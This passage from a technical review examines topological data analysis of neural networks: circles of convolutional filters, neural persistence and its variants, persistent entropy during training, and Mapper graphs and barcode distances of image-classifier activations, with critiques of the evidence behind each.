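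This result conflicts with the paper's abstract, which reports that the circle recurs "among all networks, depths, and during training". The 48 single-layer networks have no other convolutional layer where a circle could appear.

In the two-layer networks, the circle appeared in the second layer. The barcode of the pooled filters and a Mapper graph of the densest 37% of one network's 2,048 second-layer filters both support this. The single-network result shows that pooling isn't always necessary. Carlsson and Gabrielsson also report a "bullseye" in this layer, a pattern whose centre differs from its surroundings on all sides. Every pattern on the Klein bottle varies in only one direction, so the bullseye does not lie on it.

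A circle in the second layer is also harder to interpret than one in the first, because second-layer filters slide over the 64 channels that the first layer produces, but the photograph study covers only image patches. One would need to know the shape that patches from those channels form to say that the second layer matches its input.

With colour images, each first-layer filter has three slices, for red, green and blue, so 60 networks give 60 × 64 × 3 = 11,520 spatial filters. At p = 0.14 they form the primary circle, with a loop as persistent as the one from MNIST. The three slices of a filter that responds to brightness probably look alike, which would make many of the points near copies. The circle cannot be due to this duplication, because the team also found it in each colour channel separately, where each filter contributes one point.

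A looser cut, with p = 0.35 and k = 100, gave the three-circle model found in the photographs, with the primary circle strongest. In a Mapper graph with the two leading directions as lenses, the lines fall near the middle of the ring because a line has no overall gradient. The secondary circles therefore appear as paths across the ring.

The three-circle result is the closest match between filters and photographs, and the two-gradient explanation doesn't cover it. Random filters with four or five dominant directions would spread over a higher-dimensional sphere, which has no loops, whereas the three-circle model has five. The evidence would be even stronger if the paper reported the number of long bars in the barcode and the results of varying k and p separately. The three circles are reported for only one pair of values, so it is unclear how far either k or p could change before the circles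 disappeared.

The networks without max-pooling produced an unexpected shape: two circles that cross at two points. As a graph, this shape has two vertices, four edges and one component, so β1 = 4 − 2 + 1 = 3, which matches the barcode. The weaker circle is the primary circle, and the stronger is a "strange circle" that combines lines, edges and patterns that are neither.

The missing max-pooling may not explain the strange circle, because these 82 networks also had 48 filters instead of 64, had no second convolutional layer, and trained for 30,000 batches instead of 100,000. Isolating the effect of max-pooling would require removing it and changing nothing else.

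### The circle comes and goes during training

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson also looked at the filters early in training. In the greyscale networks, the primary circle appeared in the first layer at batch 400 and had broken apart by batch 500. It began to appear in the second layer at batch 2,000. In the colour networks, it appeared in the first layer at batch 300, broke apart at 500, and reappeared at 1,500 with some additional structure inside. The second layer had a circle by batch 1,000. These changes all happened in the first 3% of training.

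Published accounts differ on when the circle appears in the first layer of the greyscale networks. In *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning*, it is recognisable at batch 200 and lasts until about batch 900. Carlsson (2018), in *Using Topological Data Analysis to Understand the Behavior of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a post for a general technical audience, places it at batches 400 and 500.

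The likely reason is that Carlsson and Gabrielsson identified the circle by eye. They applied no density cut to the first layer here, and with two lenses most of the Mapper graphs were filled sheets, which they call "carpets" and describe as not topologically interesting by themselves. The circle appears in the colouring, which marks the nodes that contain the most filters, so where it begins or ends is a matter of judgement. A barcode at every step would give a firmer answer. A blog post on SymphonyAI's website (2018) does report loop lengths during training, but for networks trained on digits and house numbers. In those networks, the loop lengthened as accuracy rose.

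All three accounts agree that a circle first forms in the first layer, then gives way to something more complex, and later appears in the second layer. Carlsson suggests that the second layer has "taken over" edge detection, which frees the first layer to capture more complex patches. The study's other results count against this. The greyscale networks with a single convolutional layer also ended up without a circle, although they had no second layer to take over. In the colour networks, the first layer regained its circle after the second had formed one. An experiment could test the idea directly by fixing the second layer's filters at random values and checking whether the first layer keeps its circle.

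### VGG16 and VGG19

VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers, all with 3×3 filters, so it allows a comparison across depths within one network. Its first layer has only 3 × 64 = 192 spatial filters, too few for Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson to find any significant structure with either Mapper or a barcode. The later layers have plenty, from 64 × 64 = 4,096 in layer 2 to 512 × 512 = 262,144 in layer 13.

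The analysis used the densest 40% of layer 2 and the densest 30% of the other layers, always with k = 100. The primary circle dominated layers 2 to 12. Layers 5, 6, 8, 11, 12 and 13 also contained patterns with no counterpart on the Klein bottle. A different circle dominated layer 13, and in VGG19 it was already dominant at layer 5. This circle closely resembles the strange circle from the small networks without max-pooling. The strange circle appeared in networks with different designs and training images, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but nobody has explained what it does.

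Carlsson and Gabrielsson describe the same graphs more cautiously. They describe only layers 2 and 3 as "exactly" a primary circle. Lines from the secondary circles appear at layer 4, and higher layers contain bullseyes and crossing lines. The two descriptions are compatible, since the circle could still be the largest structure in those layers, but "dominant in layers 2 to 12" makes the network sound more uniform than it is.

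The evidence for these twelve layers comes only from Mapper graphs, with no barcodes to check the loops. The fixed k is another weakness. A filter's 100th nearest neighbour is one of about 4,100 filters in layer 2 but one of 262,000 in layer 13. The cut therefore selects broad crowded regions in the early layers and much smaller ones in the deep layers, which could explain some of the differences between layers. Scaling k with the size of the layer would have been a simple way to check this.

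The abstract claims that layers "at depths from 1 through 13" learn simple global structures, but no single network in the study shows them across that whole range. The depth 1 result comes from the small networks, because the first layer of VGG16 gave no result. The depth 13 result comes from VGG16, but the structure there is not the primary circle. It would be more accurate to say that the primary circle appears in some first layers, some second layers, and layers 2 to 12 of one large network.

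### Why filters might resemble patches

*Reparameterization through Coverings and Topological Weight Priors* (2026) gives a simple argument for expecting filters and patches to have the same shape. For a filter and a patch of fixed length, the filter's output is largest when the two have the same pattern. If common patches form a circle, filters that respond strongly to them should form one too. Zhang explains the resemblance in much the same way.

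The difficulty is that training rewards correct classification, and a strong response is only useful if it helps with that. A network also doesn't need a filter for every direction in order to measure every direction. By the formula for the primary circle, the response of an edge filter at angle θ is

cos θ · (response of X) + sin θ · (response of Y)

so two filters would provide all the others. What spoils this is the ReLU. It discards negative sums, so X alone detects a gradient from dark to light but gives zero for its reverse. Four filters, X, Y and their negatives, would be enough to recover everything. Networks that settle on a few directions are therefore just as reasonable as networks that spread their filters around the circle, and the clusters in the greyscale first layers may be a case of this. The patches alone can't decide between the two arrangements.

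Another limitation is that the study compares the filters only with patches from the photographs of Groningen, which none of these networks saw during training. Comparing them with patches from MNIST or CIFAR-10 would be a better test, but nobody computed a barcode for those patches. An even better test would be to change the training images, for example by removing all slanted edges, and check whether the matching part of the circle disappears from the filters.

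Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson call their work exploratory and say that they chose not to draw conclusions. Carlsson claimed much more in his June 2018 post, where he wrote that the analysis proves that a convolutional network "faithfully represents the underlying distributions occurring in natural images". His first evidence was the MNIST circle, which came from networks trained only on handwritten digits.

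He signed that post as a member of Ayasdi, a company that sold software for topological data analysis. A conference biography describes Carlsson as its co-founder and president, but the paper lists only his position at Stanford. The Mapper graphs in the study were made with Ayasdi's software, using its built-in rule for deciding when points belong to the same cluster. The barcodes come from Plex, a separate research program. This is a reason to give the barcodes more weight than the graphs, and to want people outside the company to reproduce the results with different software.

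### Independent checks

In a 2024 undergraduate thesis, Zhang repeated part of the study. Zhang trained 100 networks of nearly the same design on MNIST and used the same density cut and Mapper settings. The untrained filters, a random control that the original study lacked, were scattered. After 5 epochs (passes through the training images), the filters formed a circle of edges in all directions. After 20 epochs, the circle was still visible in the graph but was more diffuse, with irregular filters in the middle. The persistence diagram, which plots the same information a barcode does, no longer showed a loop.

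Zhang's result confirms that training produces the circle, but differs from the original on how long the circle lasts. Zhang no longer found the loop after 20 epochs, or about 9,400 batches, whereas Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson still found one clear loop after 40,000 batches, or about 85 epochs. The difference may come from the method, because Zhang computed persistence on the Mapper graph and not on the filters themselves. Repeating the original barcode computation on Zhang's filters would show whether the loop had really disappeared.

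For CIFAR-10, Zhang trained 50 networks on greyscale images and kept only the densest 2% of the second-layer filters. The graph of these filters had a primary circle with two secondary circles inside it after 50 epochs, but was disordered after 100. Zhang attributes the change to overfitting, in which a network improves on its training images but not on new ones. The evidence is thin, because test accuracy only fell from 66% to 65%, and the original study found its second-layer circle after about 125 epochs, in networks with higher accuracy. However, the original study randomly cropped and flipped its training images, which generally delays overfitting, so the two results may be compatible. Another possible explanation is that, with so few filters kept, a small change in density could replace most of those in the graph.

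Larger studies of filters have not looked for loops, but they do show how much of a layer the circle leaves out. Gavrikov and Keuper measure the diversity of a layer by splitting the variance of its filters into nine principal directions with shares a₁ to a₉, and computing

H = −Σ aᵢ log₁₀ aᵢ

If all nine shares are equal, as for random weights, H is log₁₀ 9, or about 0.95. If all the filters were spread evenly around the primary circle, only two directions would contribute and H would be log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. The measured average falls from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones, equivalent to a drop from about six equally important directions to about three. These figures are not strictly comparable, since Gavrikov and Keuper did not subtract each filter's mean or equalise the lengths before computing H. Still, trained layers are well away from both extremes, so the density cut removes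 much of the structure.

The same patterns have turned up in more recent networks. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"* (2025) builds on work in which researchers clustered millions of filters from networks whose filters each process a single channel. The filters fell into a few classes that resemble a Gaussian (a smooth round blob) and its derivatives, whatever the depth, the design or the training images. The first derivative of a Gaussian is a blurred edge, like those on the primary circle, and the second derivative in one direction is a blurred line, like those on the secondary circles. The blob itself, once its mean is subtracted, looks like the bullseye that Carlsson and Gabrielsson found outside the Klein bottle. These results are good independent support for the kinds of pattern they reported. They don't show whether the edges form a continuous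 circle, because a clustering method returns separate classes even when the data form an unbroken ring.

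## Topological measures of training and generalisation, 2018–2026

Researchers normally measure how well a network has learned by testing it on labelled images it has not seen. If they could measure this from the weights alone, they could use those images for training, and several groups have tried to derive such a measure from topology.

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson started from the ring formed by first-layer filters. They trained their digit networks for 40,000 batches on either MNIST or the Street View House Numbers dataset (SVHN). They then kept the densest 10% of the first-layer filters, with k = 100, and measured the longest H1 bar. Its lifetime was 1.27 after training on SVHN and 1.10 after training on MNIST.

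A long lifetime means that the filters cover the circle without large gaps and few lie away from it. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson call this "topological simplicity". They argue, in the spirit of Occam's razor, that a network is unlikely to learn a simple structure that suits only its training set, so a longer lifetime should go with better generalisation.

The paper's evidence is that networks trained on SVHN classify 54% of MNIST images correctly, whereas networks trained on MNIST classify only 11% of SVHN images correctly. But on test images from their own dataset, the SVHN networks reach about 85% accuracy and the MNIST networks about 99%, so by that measure the networks with the longer lifetime are less accurate. SVHN's digits are also more varied, which could explain both the longer lifetime and the better transfer. The paper calls the difference in lifetime significant but gives no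 spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.17 difference is due to chance.

The same team also plotted lifetime and test accuracy against the number of batches, and took the curves as a sign that the two are connected. They give no correlation coefficient, and even a high one would be weak evidence, because accuracy rises during training and then levels off, so it will correlate with anything else that drifts in one direction, such as the total size of the weights. Even the batch number has a perfect rank correlation with steadily rising accuracy, but it can't be used to distinguish a good network from a bad one trained for equally long. Adding more checkpoints from the same run doesn't solve this problem. A better test would compare many networks at the same batch to see whether those with longer lifetimes are more accurate.

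### Neural persistence

The best-known topological measure of weights uses no loops at all. Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, treat a fully connected layer as a weighted graph, with the layer's input and output neurons as vertices and its weights as edges. They take the absolute value of every weight and divide it by the largest in the whole network, so that all weights lie between 0 and 1. A threshold then falls from 1 to 0, and each edge appears when the threshold reaches its weight. Every neuron starts as its own component at 1, and a component dies when an edge joins it to another. If that edge has weight w, the lifetime is 1 − w. The neural persistence of the layer is

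NP = ( Σ (1 − w)^p )^(1/p)

where the sum runs over the edges that join two components, and p is usually 2. (Some versions add 1 to the sum for the last component, which never dies.)

Here is a small layer with two inputs and three outputs.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Input B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The edges with weights 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 appear first, and each one joins a new neuron to the rest. The edges with weights 0.2 and 0.1 only close loops, so they do not count. The four lifetimes are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which gives NP = √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09) ≈ 0.37.

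Swapping the 0.7 and the 0.2 puts the edge with weight 0.7 between input B and output 2, which are already connected, so that edge closes a loop. Output 3 then joins only when the edge with weight 0.2 is added. The lifetimes become 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, and NP rises to about 0.83. The six weights are unchanged, so the measure depends on where the large weights are as well as on how large they are.

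To compare layers of different sizes, Rieck and colleagues divide each layer's value by its theoretical maximum, then average the results over all layers. The calculation takes little compute because it consists of sorting the weights and tracking which neurons are connected. It also needs no input images.

The first experiments tested whether neural persistence responds to training. On MNIST, 100 properly trained single-layer networks had clearly different values from random weight matrices, while networks whose training had diverged had values similar to those of random Gaussian matrices. Further experiments on larger networks, with 50 runs per setting, tested two standard techniques for improving training: dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, and batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer. Both raised neural persistence.

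The main application is early stopping, ending training before a network starts to overfit. The usual rule is based on the error on a held-out validation set. Rieck and colleagues instead stop when neural persistence has not increased for a chosen number of epochs. They compared the two rules on 100 training runs with Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes, using 625 combinations of settings. On average, their rule stopped training about half an epoch earlier and reduced accuracy by 0.08 percentage points. This is useful where labelled data are scarce, because the validation images can be used for training.

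Rieck and colleagues also tried a stopping rule based on the p-norm of all the weights, a simple measure of their overall size. It never triggered, which they took as a sign that neural persistence captures something that is not visible in the weights as a whole. They did not get the neural persistence rule to work for convolutional layers, which they say will need more research.

### What neural persistence tracks

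In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) proved tighter bounds on neural persistence. The bounds suggest that it depends on the variance of the weights and on whether the large weights are concentrated on a few neurons. Low variance raises neural persistence because, in practice, most of the scaled weights are then small, so components stay separate until weak edges join them.

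Randomly rearranging the weights within a layer separates the two factors, because it keeps the variance the same but removes any concentration. Girrbach and colleagues did this for 20 linear classifiers (networks with a single layer) on each of three datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters. Neural persistence changed a lot, so the trained weights have an arrangement that affects it. Among classifiers trained on the same dataset, where the arrangement is similar, the logarithm of the variance explained about 99% of the differences in neural persistence.

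Deeper networks gave a different result. The team trained 1,440 networks with two to four layers. For each combination of design and dataset, they used a statistical test to compare each layer before and after shuffling. Shuffling made a detectable difference in 60 of 72 tests on the first layer, but in none of the 144 tests on later layers. With 20 networks per test, the tests could have missed small effects, but the changes were mostly below 0.02, about what a different random starting point produces. In these later layers, neural persistence measures little more than the variance, and takes more computation.

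The variance could also replace neural persistence in practice. With the variance as the stopping rule, networks trained for two more epochs on average than with neural persistence and reached slightly higher test accuracy. The variance also distinguished networks trained with and without dropout or batch normalisation about as well as neural persistence did. The simple alternative that Rieck and colleagues tried had failed, but the variance succeeded, so beating one baseline is not enough to show that topology contributes anything.

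Girrbach and colleagues then tried to repair the measure. Their version, deep graph persistence, first subtracts the mean of each layer's weights and divides by their standard deviation, which removes most of the influence of variance. It then replaces the average over layers with a single table that links every input of the network to every output. The strength of a path through the network is its weakest weight, and the entry for an input a and an output b is the strength of the strongest path between them:

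S(a, b) = max over paths from a to b of ( min of |w| along the path )

For example, if one path has weights 0.9 and 0.3 and another has 0.6 and 0.5, their strengths are 0.3 and 0.5, so the entry is 0.5. Applying the neural persistence formula to this table gives the new measure.

Deep graph persistence no longer follows the variance, but it worked no better as a stopping rule. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that it remains difficult to judge generalisation, or even convergence, from the weights alone. The negative result is convincing because they designed the measure and had reason to want it to work.

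They found the measure more useful for detecting corrupted inputs. They multiply each weight by the activation that enters it, so the measure depends on the image as well as the weights, and then test whether a set of images gives different values from clean images. With sets of ten CIFAR-10 images, the method detected 26% of the cases in which some pixels had been turned black. An earlier method based on neural persistence detected 16%, and two methods without topology detected 10% and 5%. For blurred images, the new method detected only 1.2%, the lowest of the four. On Fashion-MNIST with Gaussian noise, it detected 4.1%, compared with 5.8% using the network's ordinary output probabilities. The repaired measure therefore helps detect certain corruptions, but this is a different task from judging how well a network has learned.

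### Barcodes of convolutional filters

Khramtsova, Zuccon and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional Persistence as a Remedy to Neural Model Analysis*, return to the space of convolutional filters. They define Convolutional Topology Representation, a metric based on persistent homology, to estimate how well a network generalises to its test set, and study how different training methods affect the topology of the filters. The abstract gives no prediction error and names no simpler baseline, so it doesn't show that the metric estimates generalisation better than the variance of the weights does.

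Gutiérrez-del-Pozo, Rucco and Paluzo-Hidalgo (2026), in *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions*, studied when the ring of filters appears during training. They trained 100 networks on MNIST and 60 on colour CIFAR-10, using two of the designs from the 2018 study. Every 100 batches, they pooled the filters of each layer, applied the original density cuts and computed the H1 barcode.

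They summarise each barcode by its persistent entropy. If bar i has lifetime ℓᵢ and a share pᵢ = ℓᵢ / Σℓ of the total, then

PE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A barcode with a single bar has entropy 0, and one with 32 bars of equal length has entropy ln 32, or about 3.47. Entropy depends only on each bar's share of the total lifetime, so doubling every lifetime does not change it.

The team calls a barcode dispersed if at least m bars each hold a share of c or more, and condensed if the k longest bars together hold more than 1 − c. In the first MNIST layer, for example, a barcode is dispersed if at least 32 bars each hold 2.8% or more, and condensed if the two longest bars together hold over 97.2%. They prove that the entropy of any dispersed barcode exceeds that of any condensed one by at least a certain amount.

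| Dataset | Layer | Shortest bar counted | Dispersed (batches) | Condensed (batches) | Minimum entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.15 | up to 100 | after 500 | 2.68 |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.10 | many after 3,000 | before 500 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.13 | before 500 | from 11,100 | 1.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.13 | before 400 | 1,200 to 5,700 | 2.28 |

During training, the first layers go from many comparable loops (dispersed barcodes) to a few dominant ones (condensed barcodes), which fits the earlier evidence that training produces the ring. The second MNIST layer changes in the opposite direction. The second CIFAR-10 layer condenses for a while, but late in training most of its barcodes are neither dispersed nor condensed.

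The exact onsets are less reliable than they appear in the table. In all four layers, the condensed barcodes had at most k bars left after the team removed the short ones. "Condensed" therefore means having no more than k bars longer than the cutoff, and one could find the same batches by counting bars, without computing entropy. A higher cutoff would generally make a layer condense earlier. The team set the cutoffs and an upper limit for k after looking at the barcodes, and chose the remaining parameters to separate the two groups as well as possible. They report that the measured entropies always satisfied the minimum gap, but this adds no evidence because a theorem guarantees the gap for barcodes that meet its conditions.

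Pooling all the networks also leaves only one barcode per checkpoint, so each layer has a single onset with no estimate of its uncertainty. Splitting the 100 MNIST networks into ten groups of ten would have given ten onsets per layer to compare, although the density cut would need a smaller k. The abstract describes the change as a "sharp topological phase transition". This fits the first MNIST layer, where the change takes about 400 batches, better than the first CIFAR-10 layer, where it takes more than half of the 20,000 batches.

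The results also disagree with earlier ones. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson saw the first-layer circle in the colour networks long before batch 11,100. Both observations could be correct, since a ring can be visible in a Mapper graph while many smaller loops are still above the cutoff. On MNIST, a second long bar is present from batch 6,000 until training ends at batch 10,000, whereas the original study found only one loop after much longer training.

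The timing counts against the proposed link between lifetime and accuracy. The MNIST networks had already reached 99% accuracy when the second loop appeared, and the CIFAR-10 networks had stopped improving at around batch 10,000, before their first layer counted as condensed. The barcode can evidently change while accuracy does not. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues similarly conclude that the organisation of the filters is not simply a by-product of convergence.

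### Training on labels that change

*Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (Gogulapati, 2026) compares networks at the same point in training, so that two quantities don't appear related merely because both change during training. Gogulapati trained 15 fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST for 100 epochs. Five had the correct labels, five had labels shuffled once at the start, and five had labels reshuffled every epoch. Sets of three networks shared the same starting weights and image order, so only the labels differed within a set.

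The networks trained on correct labels reached 89.4% test accuracy. Those trained on labels shuffled once learned 67.9% of the shuffled labels but stayed near the chance level of 10% on the real task. Those whose labels changed during training never rose above chance on either the training labels or the real task.

Each point in the clouds is the list of one neuron's incoming weights, scaled to length 1. Gogulapati took up to 128 neurons per layer at 22 checkpoints and added up the lifetimes of all H1 bars. In the third hidden layer, chosen as the main measurement, this total averaged 4.36 over training with correct labels, 2.74 with fixed random labels and 2.58 with changing ones. Correct labels gave the highest value in all five sets.

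None of these differences is statistically significant, but with only five sets none could have been. There are 32 ways to assign the signs of the differences, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which becomes 0.4375 after correction for seven comparisons. More seeds could well confirm the result for this layer. It is more doubtful that the result holds for the whole network, because in the fourth layer the averages for correct and fixed random labels were nearly equal (5.22 and 5.13), and by the last epoch their order had reversed (4.62 and 6.03).

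In the study's most informative test, Gogulapati trained a classifier to predict from the first five epochs which kind of labels a network had received, and tested it each time on three networks it had not seen. Topological features gave 60.0% accuracy and ordinary diagnostics gave 66.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The ordinary diagnostics included the lengths of the weight vectors, the distances between them, the leading singular values of the cloud and the training loss. Combining both kinds of feature also gave 60.0%.

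The gap between 60.0% and 66.7% is one network out of 15, so it does not show that the ordinary diagnostics are better. The topological classifier was also at a disadvantage because it had 1,090 features and only 12 training examples, while the diagnostics had 94 features. A fairer test would use a small set of topological features chosen in advance and many more seeds.

So far there is no good evidence that a topological measure beats simple statistics at judging how well a network has learned. Variance did as well as neural persistence, deep graph persistence was no better as a stopping rule, and Gogulapati's loop features added nothing to ordinary diagnostics. Neither the filter study on lifetime nor the one on persistent entropy tested a simpler statistic. An obvious candidate is the share of the filters' variance that lies in their two leading directions, which should also rise as the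 filters gather around a ring.

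## Branches, loops and distances in image-network activations, 2019–2025

Unlike a filter, an activation vector comes from a known picture with a known label, so researchers can compare a branch or cluster with what its pictures contain.

### Legs, faces and fur

Rathore and colleagues built TopoAct, an interactive viewer for Mapper graphs of activations, and later used it on the language model BERT. It covers nine layers of InceptionV1, using 300 images from each of 1,000 ImageNet classes. The lens is the length of the activation vector, which is large where the layer responds strongly.

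For each node, the viewer lists the three most common classes and shows example images. It also shows a synthetic picture of the node's average vector. An algorithm makes this picture by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the layer's response points in nearly the same direction as that vector.

One branch in layer 4c starts at a node of 381 vectors, whose most common classes are rugby ball, Indian elephant and wig. One arm leads to nodes dominated by dogs and horses, with synthetic pictures that look like animal legs. The synthetic pictures on the other arm resemble distorted human faces. All the top classes on that arm contain photographs of people, mostly close-ups, although the class names have no obvious connection with faces. The branch seems to separate legs from faces, a distinction that is not among the 1,000 labels.

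Rathore and colleagues explain the mixed node by noting that images of rugby players and elephants show both legs and faces. This explanation is less certain because each image contributes only one vector, taken from a random position, so the vector for a rugby photograph may have come from a leg, a face or the grass.

Rathore and colleagues' main example of a loop has six nodes in layer 4d, dominated by dogs and foxes. In order around the loop, the synthetic pictures resemble body fur, the fur around a nose, ears (in two nodes), an unclear mixture, and eyes and noses. The nodes differ mainly in body part, not in species. On the primary circle, each filter is a slightly turned copy of its neighbour, so a full turn has to end where it began, but no similar reason explains why a path from fur to ears to eyes should return to fur. Rathore and colleagues did not check the loop with a barcode,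 so it remains a suggestion.

Both structures also cover a small part of the cloud. The 381 vectors at the branching node are about 0.13% of the total. Other nodes contain thousands of vectors, but Rathore and colleagues say their examples come from relatively small nodes because the average pictures are more meaningful there.

The choice of lens helps to produce branches. Two vectors of length r at an angle θ are

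2r · sin(θ/2)

apart, which equals r when the angle is 60 degrees. Suppose a layer has two tight bundles of vectors, 60 degrees apart, and DBSCAN clusters them with a radius of 1,000. Vectors shorter than 1,000 from both bundles end up in one cluster, and longer ones in two. As the lens moves from short to long vectors, the Mapper graph starts as a single path and then forks.

Any cloud whose vectors gather around a few directions will fork like this, even if the directions are random. A fork is therefore evidence that the vectors differ in direction, but the pictures on each arm are more informative. The position of the fork depends on the radius. Rathore and colleagues used radii of 1,000 and 1,330 for layer 4c, and in this example an increase of that proportion would move the fork outward by a third.

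### Mapper against t-SNE and UMAP

Rathore and colleagues argue that Mapper avoids the distortions of t-SNE and UMAP because it clusters the vectors in their original space. As evidence, they highlighted the vectors of the leg–face branch in t-SNE and UMAP projections of the same layer, where they were scattered over the whole plane with no visible fork.

This comparison favours Mapper, because Mapper had already found the group of vectors it used. A group picked from a UMAP projection might be just as scattered across a Mapper graph. A fairer test would start from groups that neither method had chosen, such as vectors people had labelled as legs or faces.

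Rathore and colleagues also checked the branch with principal component analysis. Projecting all 300,000 vectors showed no fork, but when they projected only the roughly 86,000 vectors in the same region of the space, the branch's vectors separated from their neighbours. They take this as confirmation that the branch is not spurious. The result confirms that these vectors differ from those around them, but it also means that an ordinary linear projection can show the branch once someone knows which region to project. The scattered projections may result as much from plotting 300,000 vectors at once as from projection itself.

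Mapper loses information because its lens reduces each vector to a single number, and it compares two vectors only if their numbers fall in the same interval. The result therefore depends on the settings. The leg–face branch comes from a graph whose radius was set separately for the layer, and the fur loop comes from a graph with the fixed radius. Rathore and colleagues do not say whether the branch or the loop appears in the other five graphs of its layer. The loop might well appear with either radius, since the two radii for layer 4d are almost the same (980 and 1,000).

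Their results for ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 to 93% accuracy, show the problem more clearly. In the last layer, one branch separates horses from deer and another separates frogs from cats, but the two branches come from graphs built with different settings. The horse–deer graph uses 40 intervals and 20% overlap, while the frog–cat graph uses 100 intervals and 40% overlap.

Mapper replaces the distortion of a projection with a choice of settings. This is still an improvement, because anyone can list the vectors in a node and measure the actual distances between them. But a branch that appears at one setting is no more trustworthy than a cluster that appears in one UMAP plot. Counting how many of the six graphs contain a given branch would be a simple way to identify the stable ones. Without such a count, and without a control, TopoAct's branches and loops are visualisations that suggest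 hypotheses.

### Distances between layers

Researchers usually compare Mapper graphs by eye, but they can calculate a well-defined distance between two barcodes. Purvine and colleagues used such a distance to compare the 17 convolutional layers of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They ran 1,000 test images through a network and, at each layer, took each image's longest activation vector, which comes from the position where the layer responds most strongly.

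They turned each layer's barcode into a persistence diagram, which plots every bar as a point with its birth on the horizontal axis and its death on the vertical axis. They then measured the sliced Wasserstein distance between diagrams. This calculation projects both diagrams onto a line, pairs the projected points in order, adds up the gaps between paired points, and averages the total over lines at all angles.

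For example, one diagram may have a single bar from 1 to 3 and another a single bar from 1 to 2. Because diagrams can have different numbers of points, the method first adds to each diagram a copy of the other's points, moved to the nearest point on the diagonal, where birth equals death. The diagrams become {(1, 3), (1.5, 1.5)} and {(1, 2), (2, 2)}. On the vertical axis, the method pairs 1.5 with 2 and 3 with 2, and the differences add up to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. On the horizontal axis, it pairs 1 with 1 and 1.5 with 2, for a total of 0.5. The distance is the average of these totals over all angles.

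The distances between layers formed a grid-like pattern. Other researchers had found a similar pattern with a non-topological measure and attributed it to shortcut connections, which in this type of network add a layer's input to a later layer's output.

To find out how much the distances depend on chance, Purvine and colleagues compared their 100 networks, which differ only in their random starting points. They listed the distances from one layer of a network, model A, to every layer of model A, and then from the same layer to every layer of another network. They then correlated the two lists. For layer 9, the correlation averaged about 0.907 over the 99 other networks. Averaged over all layers of model A, it was about 0.910.

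Different training runs reproduce this measurement, so it is more than a visualisation, but it is less clear what it measures. A barcode grows when all the vectors in a cloud grow, and Purvine and colleagues do not mention rescaling the clouds before comparing them. Typical spacing differs between layers. In their Mapper experiments with the same type of network, the clustering radii for foreground vectors ranged from 4.99 at layer 4 to 11.87 at layer 12. If the network's design fixes how long the vectors in each layer tend to be, networks with different starting points would have similar distances even if their clouds had very different shapes. Scaling every cloud to the same average spacing would test this.

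All 100 networks were trained, so the correlation also doesn't separate what they learned from what their design imposes. Repeating the measurement on untrained networks would help.

Purvine and colleagues also tested whether the distance is sensitive to damage. They deleted principal components from a layer's cloud and measured the distance between the original and damaged versions. They counted the damage as detectable if this distance exceeded the average distance to the same layer in the other 99 networks. Detection depended heavily on the layer's depth. They concluded that the distance fails this sensitivity test, as does CKA, a widely used non-topological similarity measure. A small distance between two layers is therefore weak evidence that they represent images in the same way.

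### Purity in Mapper graphs

Purvine and colleagues also made Mapper graphs from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using the length of each activation vector as the lens. In the last layer, short vectors of many classes share a central region, and long vectors form branches that mostly contain one class each. The mixed centre is expected, since short vectors are always close together. Earlier layers separate the classes less clearly.

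To put numbers on this, they defined the purity of a node as

α = 1 / (number of classes in the node)

The purity of a vector is the average purity of the nodes that contain it, and the purity of a class is the average over its vectors. A node with only deer has purity 1, and a node with deer and horses has purity 1/2. The formula ignores proportions, so a node with 99 deer and one horse scores the same as a node with 50 of each. It also favours small nodes, because a node of five vectors can't contain more than five classes.

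Purity rose with depth across the layers examined (4, 8, 12, 13, 15 and 16). The paper reports the values only as plots, but states that the highest purity of any class was slightly below 0.6. A class whose vectors all lay in nodes with two classes would have a purity of 0.5, so even the best-separated class shared many of its nodes with others.

The paper doesn't report purity for shuffled labels, which would show how much of the purity comes from node size. It also doesn't compare purity with a simpler measure, such as how often a vector's nearest neighbour has the same label. The images came from the training set, so new images might separate less well. The rise in purity fits a classifier's need to separate classes by the end, and a nearest-neighbour measure would probably show it too.

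The choice of positions changed the graphs more than it changed purity. To find foreground positions, Purvine and colleagues used software to separate the object from its background, then chose the positions influenced by the parts of the image with the most object pixels. With vectors from these positions, classes already formed branches at layer 15. The branches at that layer were less obvious with random positions. Using the five best positions per image gave slightly higher purity than other choices, and random positions gave lower purity.

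Background vectors also separated the classes at layers 15 and 16, which the team takes as a sign that the background matters for classification. This is plausible, since ships are usually on water, but a background vector can also carry information about the object, because each position this deep in the network responds to a large part of a 32×32 image. Repeating the experiment with the object painted over would settle the question. The comparison at layer 15 also used different clustering radii, about 8.5 for foreground vectors and 4.2 for random ones, which could account for some of the difference between the graphs.

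For the noise test, the team kept the radii the same, added Gaussian noise to every pixel and looked at the last layer. The graphs barely changed at a standard deviation of 0.1, but classes became harder to tell apart as the noise increased. With the five best foreground positions, clear branches remained at 0.3. The last layers of four ImageNet networks (ResNet-18, AlexNet and two versions of Inception) also had branches for ten classes. These repetitions make it likely that branches are common in image classifiers, although all the tests used the same lens.

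### Falling Betti numbers

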